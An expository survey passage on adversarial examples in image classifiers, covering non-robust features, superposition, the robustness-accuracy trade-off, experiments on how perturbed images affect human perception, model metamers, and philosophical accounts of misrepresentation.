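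Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of perturbed image is. For each attacked network, they trained four more of the same design, starting from different random weights. If a perturbation also moves the average output of these four towards the wrong class, they count it as using features of the data. If the average output hardly changes, they call it an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, a large share of the successful small perturbations were bugs, while larger ones mostly used features. Adversarial training protected against the bugs and raised the size of change needed to reverse features to around 32/255.

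A second test supports the distinction. The researchers mirrored, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the perturbed images. Images from the usual search kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time, which suggests that their effect depends on an exact arrangement of pixels.

### What counts as useful

Nakkiran also thinks the definition of a non-robust feature is too loose to be informative about the data. One can take a robust measure of furriness and add to it a thousand times the strength of some pattern that never occurs in ordinary photographs. The new feature equals the original on ordinary photographs, so it is just as useful, but adding a trace of the pattern to a photograph can reverse it. This works for any robust feature, so by definition every collection of photographs contains useful, non-robust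 features.

The next-class experiment can exclude such constructions. Reversing this feature would add the meaningless pattern to a cat but leave its fur unchanged. The new network would then associate fur with the label "deer" and do badly on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments establish more than their formulas express. The second premise therefore depends on the experiment, because the definition leaves open whether such features are real properties of the photographs.

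Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that even the experiment sets the standard too low. It measures usefulness for one task, predicting labels, and a meaningless mark would pass if it happened to go with a label. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that train without labels. They tried three such methods:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture.
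- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing parts of a picture.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

Following Ilyas's first experiment, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to build a robust version of CIFAR-10 and an ordinary network to build a non-robust one. They trained networks on each version with every method, then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' features. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves from ordinary photographs. The lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version. On a larger collection, the ratio for the non-robust version was 0.645 with labels but only 0.141 with diffusion training. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

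This result is consistent with the definition of usefulness, which is about predicting labels. A faint pattern can be excellent evidence of a class but help little in filling in a missing patch, because getting the pattern wrong would hardly change the pixels. The result counts against the stronger idea that any good learner would find non-robust features in photographs, since whether a network learns them depends partly on its training task.

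### Why the same changes fool separate networks

Non-robust features would explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. Two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of photograph can learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features affects both. In the example with 10,000 cues, shifting each cue against the true class fools any classifier that relies on their sum.

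To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images made with a network called ResNet-50, then measured how well each classified ordinary photographs. ResNet-50's perturbed images most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this training. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's images fit the same pattern, since they rarely fool other networks and networks trained on them learn almost nothing.

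Li, Wang and colleagues found that perturbed images transfer well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. So for the images to transfer well, the networks have to learn similar features, and training on the same source of photographs isn't enough to ensure that. How similar the features are depends more on the training method than on the design.

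Transfer can also happen without brittle features. In the clusters that Frei and colleagues studied, it would come from the way gradient training combines robust features, so we can't tell from transfer alone which of the two causes it. The next-class experiment is more direct evidence for brittle features, because it shows that a new network can learn something true about ordinary photographs from the changes.

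### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues added one strong cue to the 10,000 weak ones. The strong cue is either +1 or −1 and indicates the true class 95% of the time. An attacker who can shift each cue by only 0.06 can't reverse the strong cue's sign, so a classifier that uses only this cue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. A classifier that uses the weak cues can exceed 99% accuracy on ordinary pictures but fails almost completely under attack.

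They proved that no classifier can have both advantages. The two classes are equally common. In 5% of all pictures, the strong cue points to the wrong class, while the weak cues still lean towards the right one. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of these unusual pictures wrong, even if it makes all its mistakes there. An attacker now shifts the weak cues in every picture. In 95% of pictures, the strong cue still points to the true class and the weak cues lean towards the other, so they look exactly like the unusual pictures of the other class. If the classifier gets only a fifth of the unusual pictures wrong, it must give four fifths of these attacked ones the wrong label. In the remaining 5%, all the cues now favour the wrong class. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong cue is right with probability p and the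 classifier's ordinary error rate is e,

accuracy under attack ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 96% accurate on ordinary pictures could be at most 76% accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy is part of the task.

Photographs may not resemble this task, since people recognise objects in them accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that is easy to fool. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Nakkiran has proposed another explanation, which is that accuracy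 falls because the available networks are too simple for the more complex classifiers that robustness requires.

On CIFAR-10, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison was still about six percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the best ordinary one. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes this trade-off between robustness and accuracy as hard to handle and lists attempts to reduce it, such as adding unlabelled images or balancing the two aims in the loss. Recent theory shows that the two aims can conflict, but not by how much for photographs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer and artificial data, that adversarial training lowers accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited examples, except in a special case.

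The accuracy lost through adversarial training also depends on the test images. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on medical images, first on the usual test sets and then on copies with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar faults.

| Images | Training | Usual test set | Degraded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
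| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered scores by 10 to 12 points on clean images and raised them by 21 to 33 points on degraded ones. The researchers did not try training the ordinary networks on degraded images too, which might have reduced the gain. They used small images with artificial faults, not scans from other hospitals.

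A non-robust feature that is useful on average can still point to the wrong class in a particular photograph, even when no attacker has altered it. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks on those images.

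## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Non-robust features are patterns in the photographs, and the experiments on them don't show how a network stores the features it learns. A newer explanation of why perturbed images fool classifiers is that the stored features overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlaps. Features overlap when a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls superposition.

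### How features share dimensions

On this view, each feature is a direction in feature space, and a layer's values are a weighted sum of directions:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

Here h is the list of the layer's values, f₁ is the direction of the first feature, with length 1, and a₁ is how strongly that feature is present. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. In 512 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 0.04.

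Sharing dimensions works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most pictures. Suppose a layer has one dimension and stores "fur" as +1 and "wheels" as −1. The next layer can read fur by keeping positive values and wheels by keeping negative ones. This fails only when a picture contains both features. If each appears independently in 5% of pictures, both appear together in 0.25%. The step that sets negative values to zero is essential. Without it, any method of reading the two features misses at least half of the variation in each (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

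Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present, each of its two neighbours also appears to be present, at 0.31 times the strength.

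This false signal is interference. When the next layer reads feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The first term is the feature itself and the rest is interference. Suppose 50 other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary picture might contain two of them at full strength, which adds 0.2 to the target. The network can remove this interference by learning a threshold of 0.3. An attacker instead activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2, which adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, as much as the target feature at full strength.

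If the attacker can change any feature by at most 0.2, changing the target feature directly would add only 0.2 to it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, as they do with pixels, leaving a typical shift of 0.14, which the threshold would remove.

### Toy networks with a hundred features

Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition increased. More data would not solve this, because with sparse features the best solution uses superposition even with unlimited data. The researchers were hesitant to say how far superposition explains why perturbed images fool classifiers in practice.

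Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea further. Their toy networks squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W holds the directions of the features, b holds the thresholds, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The networks reconstruct their inputs and don't assign classes, so the damage from an attack is the increase in reconstruction error. Each attack changes the input by 10% of its average size.

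The researchers trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, with features present between 100% and 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition and more damage. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between damage and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99. With a standard gradient attack, the one exception was a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, which may leave an attacker little overlap to exploit.

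Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so this experiment can't completely isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, have made the networks harder to attack. They also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping the data the same and training the networks adversarially, which made the networks more robust and led them to store fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks often resisted attack better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

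### Looking for superposition in real networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained on the values of one layer. It approximates those values as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Its reconstruction error is the difference between this sum and the original values.

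Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. One version was trained normally, and the other three were adversarially trained against increasingly large changes to the images. With the same number of directions per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, which would leave the autoencoder fewer features to capture and less overlap to untangle, and they could think of no other cause.

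Lower reconstruction error has at least one other possible explanation. Values that vary mainly along a few directions are easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports a similar drop in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where adversarial training lowered the error by 2.65%. A measure that needs no autoencoder showed that the layer's variation had also become more concentrated in its leading directions. Autoencoder results also call for caution because Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

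Perturbed images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average. A one-step attack raised this only to 128, but a many-step attack raised it to 351. The larger increase would be expected if attacks activate many unrelated features, but an autoencoder might also use more features for any input unlike its training data.

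Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a less tidy result. They computed each feature's share p of the total activity and counted "effective features" as

F = exp(−Σ p log p)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units.

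If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that in small networks it cut the number of effective features by up to 60% when there were ten classes to learn, but could double the number when there were only two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while deep layers gained up to four times as many. Wider networks gained more. They suggest that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while those without it discard features. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to learn the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. But the two studies used different measures, and Bereska and colleagues warn that theirs depends on the autoencoder's settings and is better for comparing networks than for counting features.

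In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis changed the network's robustness and looked for a change in superposition. They could not test the reverse, because they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and see whether the network became easier or harder to fool.

### A bottleneck in a vision transformer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). They put a bottleneck, a layer with few dimensions, just before a classifier's final scores, so they could read each class's direction from the weights without an autoencoder. Some ordinary classifiers already have fewer dimensions than classes at this point. ResNet-18, for example, has 512 dimensions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

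They began with an artificial task. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct class after any change, and they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct class did not. To raise class k above class j, the most efficient attack changes each input i in proportion to

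fᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where fᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input and the w's are the directions of the two classes. In a network with 30 classes and 10 dimensions, the changes found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with this formula, against 0 for random changes.

With a two-dimensional bottleneck, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 31.0% with three and 11.1% with four. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

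Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs. In one example, the change that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. The table shows the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. The last column is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the classes not involved in the attack.

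| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The correlation supports the idea that attacks follow the overlaps, but part of the correlation comes from the design. With two dimensions, all ten scores depend on two numbers, so the other classes' scores can hardly change independently.

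The accuracy under attack is harder to reconcile with the theory. Giving every class its own dimension removed all successful attacks in the artificial task, but barely helped the vision transformer. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, since accuracy under attack stayed low even in the widest version of the transformer. This suggests that crowding in the last layer is not the main reason these transformers are easy to fool. The experiment did not change earlier layers, so superposition there might still be the main reason.

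They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The evidence that it is sufficient comes from the artificial task. The simplest network that Vardi and colleagues analysed is an example of vulnerability without superposition, since every training point had its own axis and a small change still flipped the labels.

### Shared arrangements and transfer

Superposition could also explain transfer, where a change that fools one network also fools another. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, the same features interfere in both, so a change that exploits the interference in one should work on the other. The arrangements can differ by a rotation, because rotating all the features together leaves their overlaps unchanged.

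Stevinson and colleagues argue that the data determine how a network arranges its features. Features that often occur together would interfere often, so training tends to place them where they interfere least. To test this, they varied how the inputs in the artificial task occurred together and trained networks from different random weights. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern linked all the classes, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

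Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights also developed similar overlaps, with "cat" closer to "dog", for example. But the transfer rates come from the artificial task, so they don't show how much of the transfer between real classifiers comes from similar overlaps. When training started from a transformer already trained on millions of other photographs, the network classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the order of its class directions varied randomly between runs. Measuring transfer between these networks could help show whether shared arrangements explain it, because if they do, perturbed images should transfer poorly.

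### Rival or mechanism

Superposition could be how non-robust features make a network easy to fool. In the next-class experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on slightly altered photographs with apparently wrong labels, and it learned to recognise ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition explains this result. They propose that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

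Interference alone explains that result poorly. A new network, starting from random weights, shouldn't learn what a deer looks like from traces of 50 features unrelated to deer. However, the most efficient attack on a feature also raises the feature itself, and a new network can learn from that part of the change because it is real evidence of a deer. Interference might instead explain images like Nakkiran's, which fool one network but are almost useless for training another.

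*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, an earlier paper by Elimadi (2026), combines the two explanations in another way. Elimadi used the toy network with 100 features and 20 units, but multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The 30 strong features stood for robust features and the 70 faint ones for non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition.

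The design makes this outcome unsurprising. At the sparsest level, the attack could change the input by a total of roughly 1, while a faint feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could easily erase or fake it. The network was also reconstructing its input rather than classifying it, so "non-robust" here means faint, not misleading about a class. If Elimadi is right about real networks, the ResNet-18 findings become weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability, because discarding non-robust features would reduce superposition even if interference had never helped an attacker.

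The two explanations conflict over what makes a feature easy to exploit. Ilyas and colleagues think it depends on whether a small change to the picture can reverse the feature. Stevinson and colleagues think it depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them.

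Researchers could test whether interference or non-robust features are the main cause by widening a network until every feature has a direction at right angles to all the others, while keeping the features the same. If interference is the main cause, most perturbed images should stop fooling the network, but if non-robust features are, the images should work about as well as before, because an attacker can reverse a faint pattern however the network stores it. In the example with 10,000 weak cues, each cue already has its own dimension, and a shift of 0.06 per cue still reverses the answer.

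*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) lists as an open question whether forcing features closer to right angles would make networks harder to fool. This is difficult to test because the features must stay the same, and a wider network may use its extra dimensions to represent new ones. Researchers would need a reliable way to list a network's features to know whether this had happened.

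## How people and animals are fooled

Non-robust features and superposition both explain failures in artificial networks. People and animals also sort what they see by learned or inherited features, so engineered inputs might fool them too. Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, so to test this, researchers have to engineer images using artificial networks and then show them to people.

### Small shifts in what people answer

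Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, since an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They added a layer to the front of some networks to blur the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, enough for people to notice.

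Thirty-eight people saw the photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering noise, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". They also saw photographs with the pattern of changes added upside down, which has the same strength but hardly affects networks. People made more errors when the pattern was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the difference was probably between 4 and 9 percentage points. Their first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants as this one, so it may well be the same data and not a second confirmation.

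Altering a picture of a cat can make the cat harder to recognise without making it look like a dog. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran trials in which both of the answers people could choose were wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of an airplane so that networks would label it "dog", then ask people whether it showed a cat or a dog. In all three groups of pictures, people chose the targeted class more than half of the time. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically reliable in the slowest third of answers.

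Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller changes. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two altered copies of one photograph for as long as they liked. For example, the researchers altered one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps, people's answers matched the networks' prediction in 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers of a network not used to make the images matched in 85.3%. Averaged over changes of 2 to 16 steps, people's answers matched in about 56% of trials.

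These changes influence people without necessarily fooling them. A change influences a viewer if it makes some answer more likely than a control change of the same size does. It fools the viewer if they settle on a wrong answer when the right one is available. A change that raises the chance of someone calling an omelette a cat from 1% to 3% has influenced that person, but they will still almost always call it an omelette. The altered panda, by contrast, fooled GoogLeNet. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify altered pictures one at a time, even with changes of 16 steps.

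Elsayed's participants sometimes chose a wrong answer when the right one was available, but they had seen the picture for less than a tenth of a second. In an untimed version with equally strong changes to the pictures, 50 people sorting cats from dogs were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the pattern was inverted. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may simply have hidden important parts of the animal.

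Elsayed and colleagues suggest that extra time helps because the brain has many connections running back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which the networks they used lack. But they also say that people with plenty of time might be just as easy to fool with images that can't be found by searching on a network without such connections. So although an experiment that relies on transfer can show that people are vulnerable, a failure to fool them doesn't show that they are safe.

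### Guessing the machine's label

People see no object in a fooling image, but they can guess the machine's label for it better than chance. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved and several other kinds of engineered input. They told people that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random label from another picture, and 98% of them did better than chance.

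In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected to counting how many people beat chance. They reanalysed the results by calculating how often people agreed with the network.

| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
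| Patterns, 48 labels to guess from | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static, 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading surface texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, a person beats chance by choosing the machine's label for two of the 48 pictures. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who beat chance as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who matched it exactly once. By this method, about 45% of people choosing labels at random would count as agreeing. Of the 335 participants in the two 48-label tasks, none matched the machine on as many as half of the pictures.

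Much of the agreement came from a few pictures. One that the network labelled "chainlink fence" does look like a chainlink fence, but for 21 of the 48 pictures, people agreed with the network no more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colours and curves to rule out unlikely labels. To test this, they chose ten of the pictures and offered people four labels for each. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain such a curve. Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had chosen its label with over 99% confidence from 1,000 classes, including the alternatives offered to people.

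They also found images that people could not decipher at all. When they made static by following the gradient, people's agreement with the network was at chance, and it was not reliably higher for any single image. In another test, people chose between the networks' label and competing labels for 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. They chose the networks' label less often than chance.

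The above-chance results show that some fooling images contain cues that people can use. But an orange curve only narrows the choice to a group of classes for a person, while the network picks a single class from the same evidence. Agreement among networks also doesn't reliably predict what people see, so networks must share some features with one another that they don't share with us.

### When the altered picture misleads people too

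Image changes designed using an adversarially trained network can also mislead people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as "dog", "crab" or "insect". Changes designed using the ordinary network hardly affected their answers, but changes of the same size designed using the adversarially trained network made about 90% of answers differ from the original category. When the researchers designed changes to make people see a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

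These were the largest changes in the main comparison, with a pixel distance of 30. That is about 11 times the change to the panda, and equivalent to moving every pixel value by about 20 of 255 steps, but still less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Slightly longer viewing made little difference. Fooling people usually took about twice as large a change as fooling a comparable robust network.

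The size of a change alone does not explain whether it fools people. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people with no time limit averaged above 93% accuracy on photographs covered with a geometric mask chosen for its success against models. The robust network's changes, by contrast, add something people recognise, such as the parts of a crab.

If a photograph of a dog is altered so that most people see a crab, "crab" may be the right description of the picture, so it is debatable whether the picture fools anyone. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the label people gave the original photograph as correct and assuming that their changes were too small to alter the true class. They noted that research on fooling people without a time limit would need a better standard.

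The same problem affects the scores of robust networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that classified 73.71% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 images it got wrong. The researchers judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of those 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

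That is about 284 images, or 11% of the network's errors. In the other 89%, the attack did not mislead most people in the same way. Leaving out the 727 unclear images raises the network's score only to 79.49%, so they explain a small part of its failures. The comparison with human accuracy also favours people. The researchers estimated average human accuracy at 90.46% by assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right, and no attack had targeted people.

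### Images that match only inside a network

In all of these experiments, a small change separates two images that people would group together. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite error, in which a network fails to separate images that people find completely different.

To make a model metamer, researchers adjust random noise until one layer of a network gives almost the same values for it as for a photograph, much as Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt their training images. The resulting image differs from the photograph, but the network gives both the same label because every later layer depends only on the matched one. Unlike a fooling image, which has to match only a class, a metamer has to match everything the layer retains about one photograph.

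If networks ignored the same differences as people, people should recognise a metamer of a dog as a dog. About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy on those from the last layers was close to chance for all ten standard networks tested. Many of these last-layer images look like noise. Training without labels did not solve the problem, nor did training on repainted photographs to make the network rely less on texture.

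Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Training on random noise did not have the same effect. Resistance to attack was not enough by itself to make metamers easier to recognise. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted attack did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks about equally well, yet people recognised the metamers of one far better. Some other effect of adversarial training must make networks respond more like people.

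The metamers that people could recognise were generally those that other networks could recognise too. This suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that other networks detect, beyond those the task requires it to ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this with evidence that images matched to the late layers of several networks at once can look natural, while those matched to a single network remain unrecognisable.

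Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how many unrecognisable images a network accepts. They collected images that a CIFAR-10 network assigned to one class with over 90% confidence, starting each from noise. Then they measured in how many directions the collection spreads out:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

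Each λ is the variance along one direction. The dimension is 3,072 if the images vary equally in all 3,072 directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. It was about 3,060 for the network's images and about 10 for real photographs of a class. The researchers argue that the set of images a network would call a cat nearly fills the space of possible pictures, so every picture lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose image sets had smaller dimensions were more robust.

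The comparison makes people look more selective than they are. It compares everything the network accepts with photographs alone, but people would also accept a cat photograph with faint static added in any direction. High dimension may make attacks easier, but the researchers' simplified model doesn't bring the boundary close enough to explain perturbed images. In that model, filling all the dimensions reduces the typical distance from a random picture to the set from about 22 to about 7, while a standard attack on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, moves an image at most 1.7.

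Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks place the boundaries between classes where people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 strange but recognisable pictures that two robust networks classified differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. On the pictures where it was one of the two networks that disagreed, each of the four networks predicted people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time.

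The networks' agreement with people had to average 50%, because the two networks disagree on every picture and a person's label matches exactly one of them. That average therefore doesn't show that the networks match people poorly. The figures do show that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others. A better measure comes from 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore use some of the same criteria as people, enough to find changes that alter what people see, but they still disagree with people on pictures that people find fairly easy.

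### Gull chicks, frogs and hoverflies

Animals also respond to imitations, sometimes more strongly than to the real thing. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands near the tip than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker is a close parallel, because it made classifiers answer "toaster" more often than a picture of a real toaster did.

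A frog snaps at small dark things that move like insects, even if they are pellets. Many harmless hoverflies have the yellow and black bands of wasps, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps often leave them alone. Hoverflies that birds take for wasps survive more often and leave more offspring, so their markings come to fit the rule birds use to recognize wasps, without anyone designing them. Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search produced fooling images in much the same way.

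The bird's rule of avoiding banded insects may be a good one even though it is sometimes wrong. Suppose one banded insect in five is a wasp, a harmless one provides one meal, and a sting does as much harm as losing ten meals. If the bird ate every banded insect, it would gain an average of 0.8 meals per insect and lose 2 to stings, so it does better to avoid them all. It misses four meals in every five insects, but a rule that let it eat those four could leave it worse off if it also led to more stings.

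### What makes a response a mistake

People can say that a classifier is wrong because they supplied the labels, but a gull chick's responses have no such labels to be checked against. If the chick's response simply means "something long, thin and red", then the chick is not mistaken when it responds to the rod, which fits that description better than a gull's bill does.

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Misrepresentation* (1986) that a state can be wrong only if it has the function of indicating something, as a fuel gauge does. His test case was a group of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer them down towards the oxygen-free water they need. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. One could say that the magnets misrepresent where the safe water is, or that they correctly indicate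 the direction of the local magnetic field.

Dretske thought that nothing in an organism as simple as the bacterium settles the matter, but that an animal that can keep learning new signs of the same thing is different. If a bird learns to recognise danger by a shape, then a sound, then a smell, its alarm can't just mean that shape, because the signs change while the danger stays the same. A classifier whose weights no longer change learns no new signs, so by this test it is closer to the bacterium. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske put more weight on history. He argued that learning gives an internal state its function by putting the state to use because of what it indicated. Training did something similar to the score for "panda", so on this view a low score for the altered panda would be a real mistake.

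In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan instead explained a signal's meaning by how the rest of the organism uses it. A frog's snapping and digestion help it only when what it catches is food. The signal that triggers the snap therefore means food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. A signal need not be reliable to have a meaning. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn others of danger, and a slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms.

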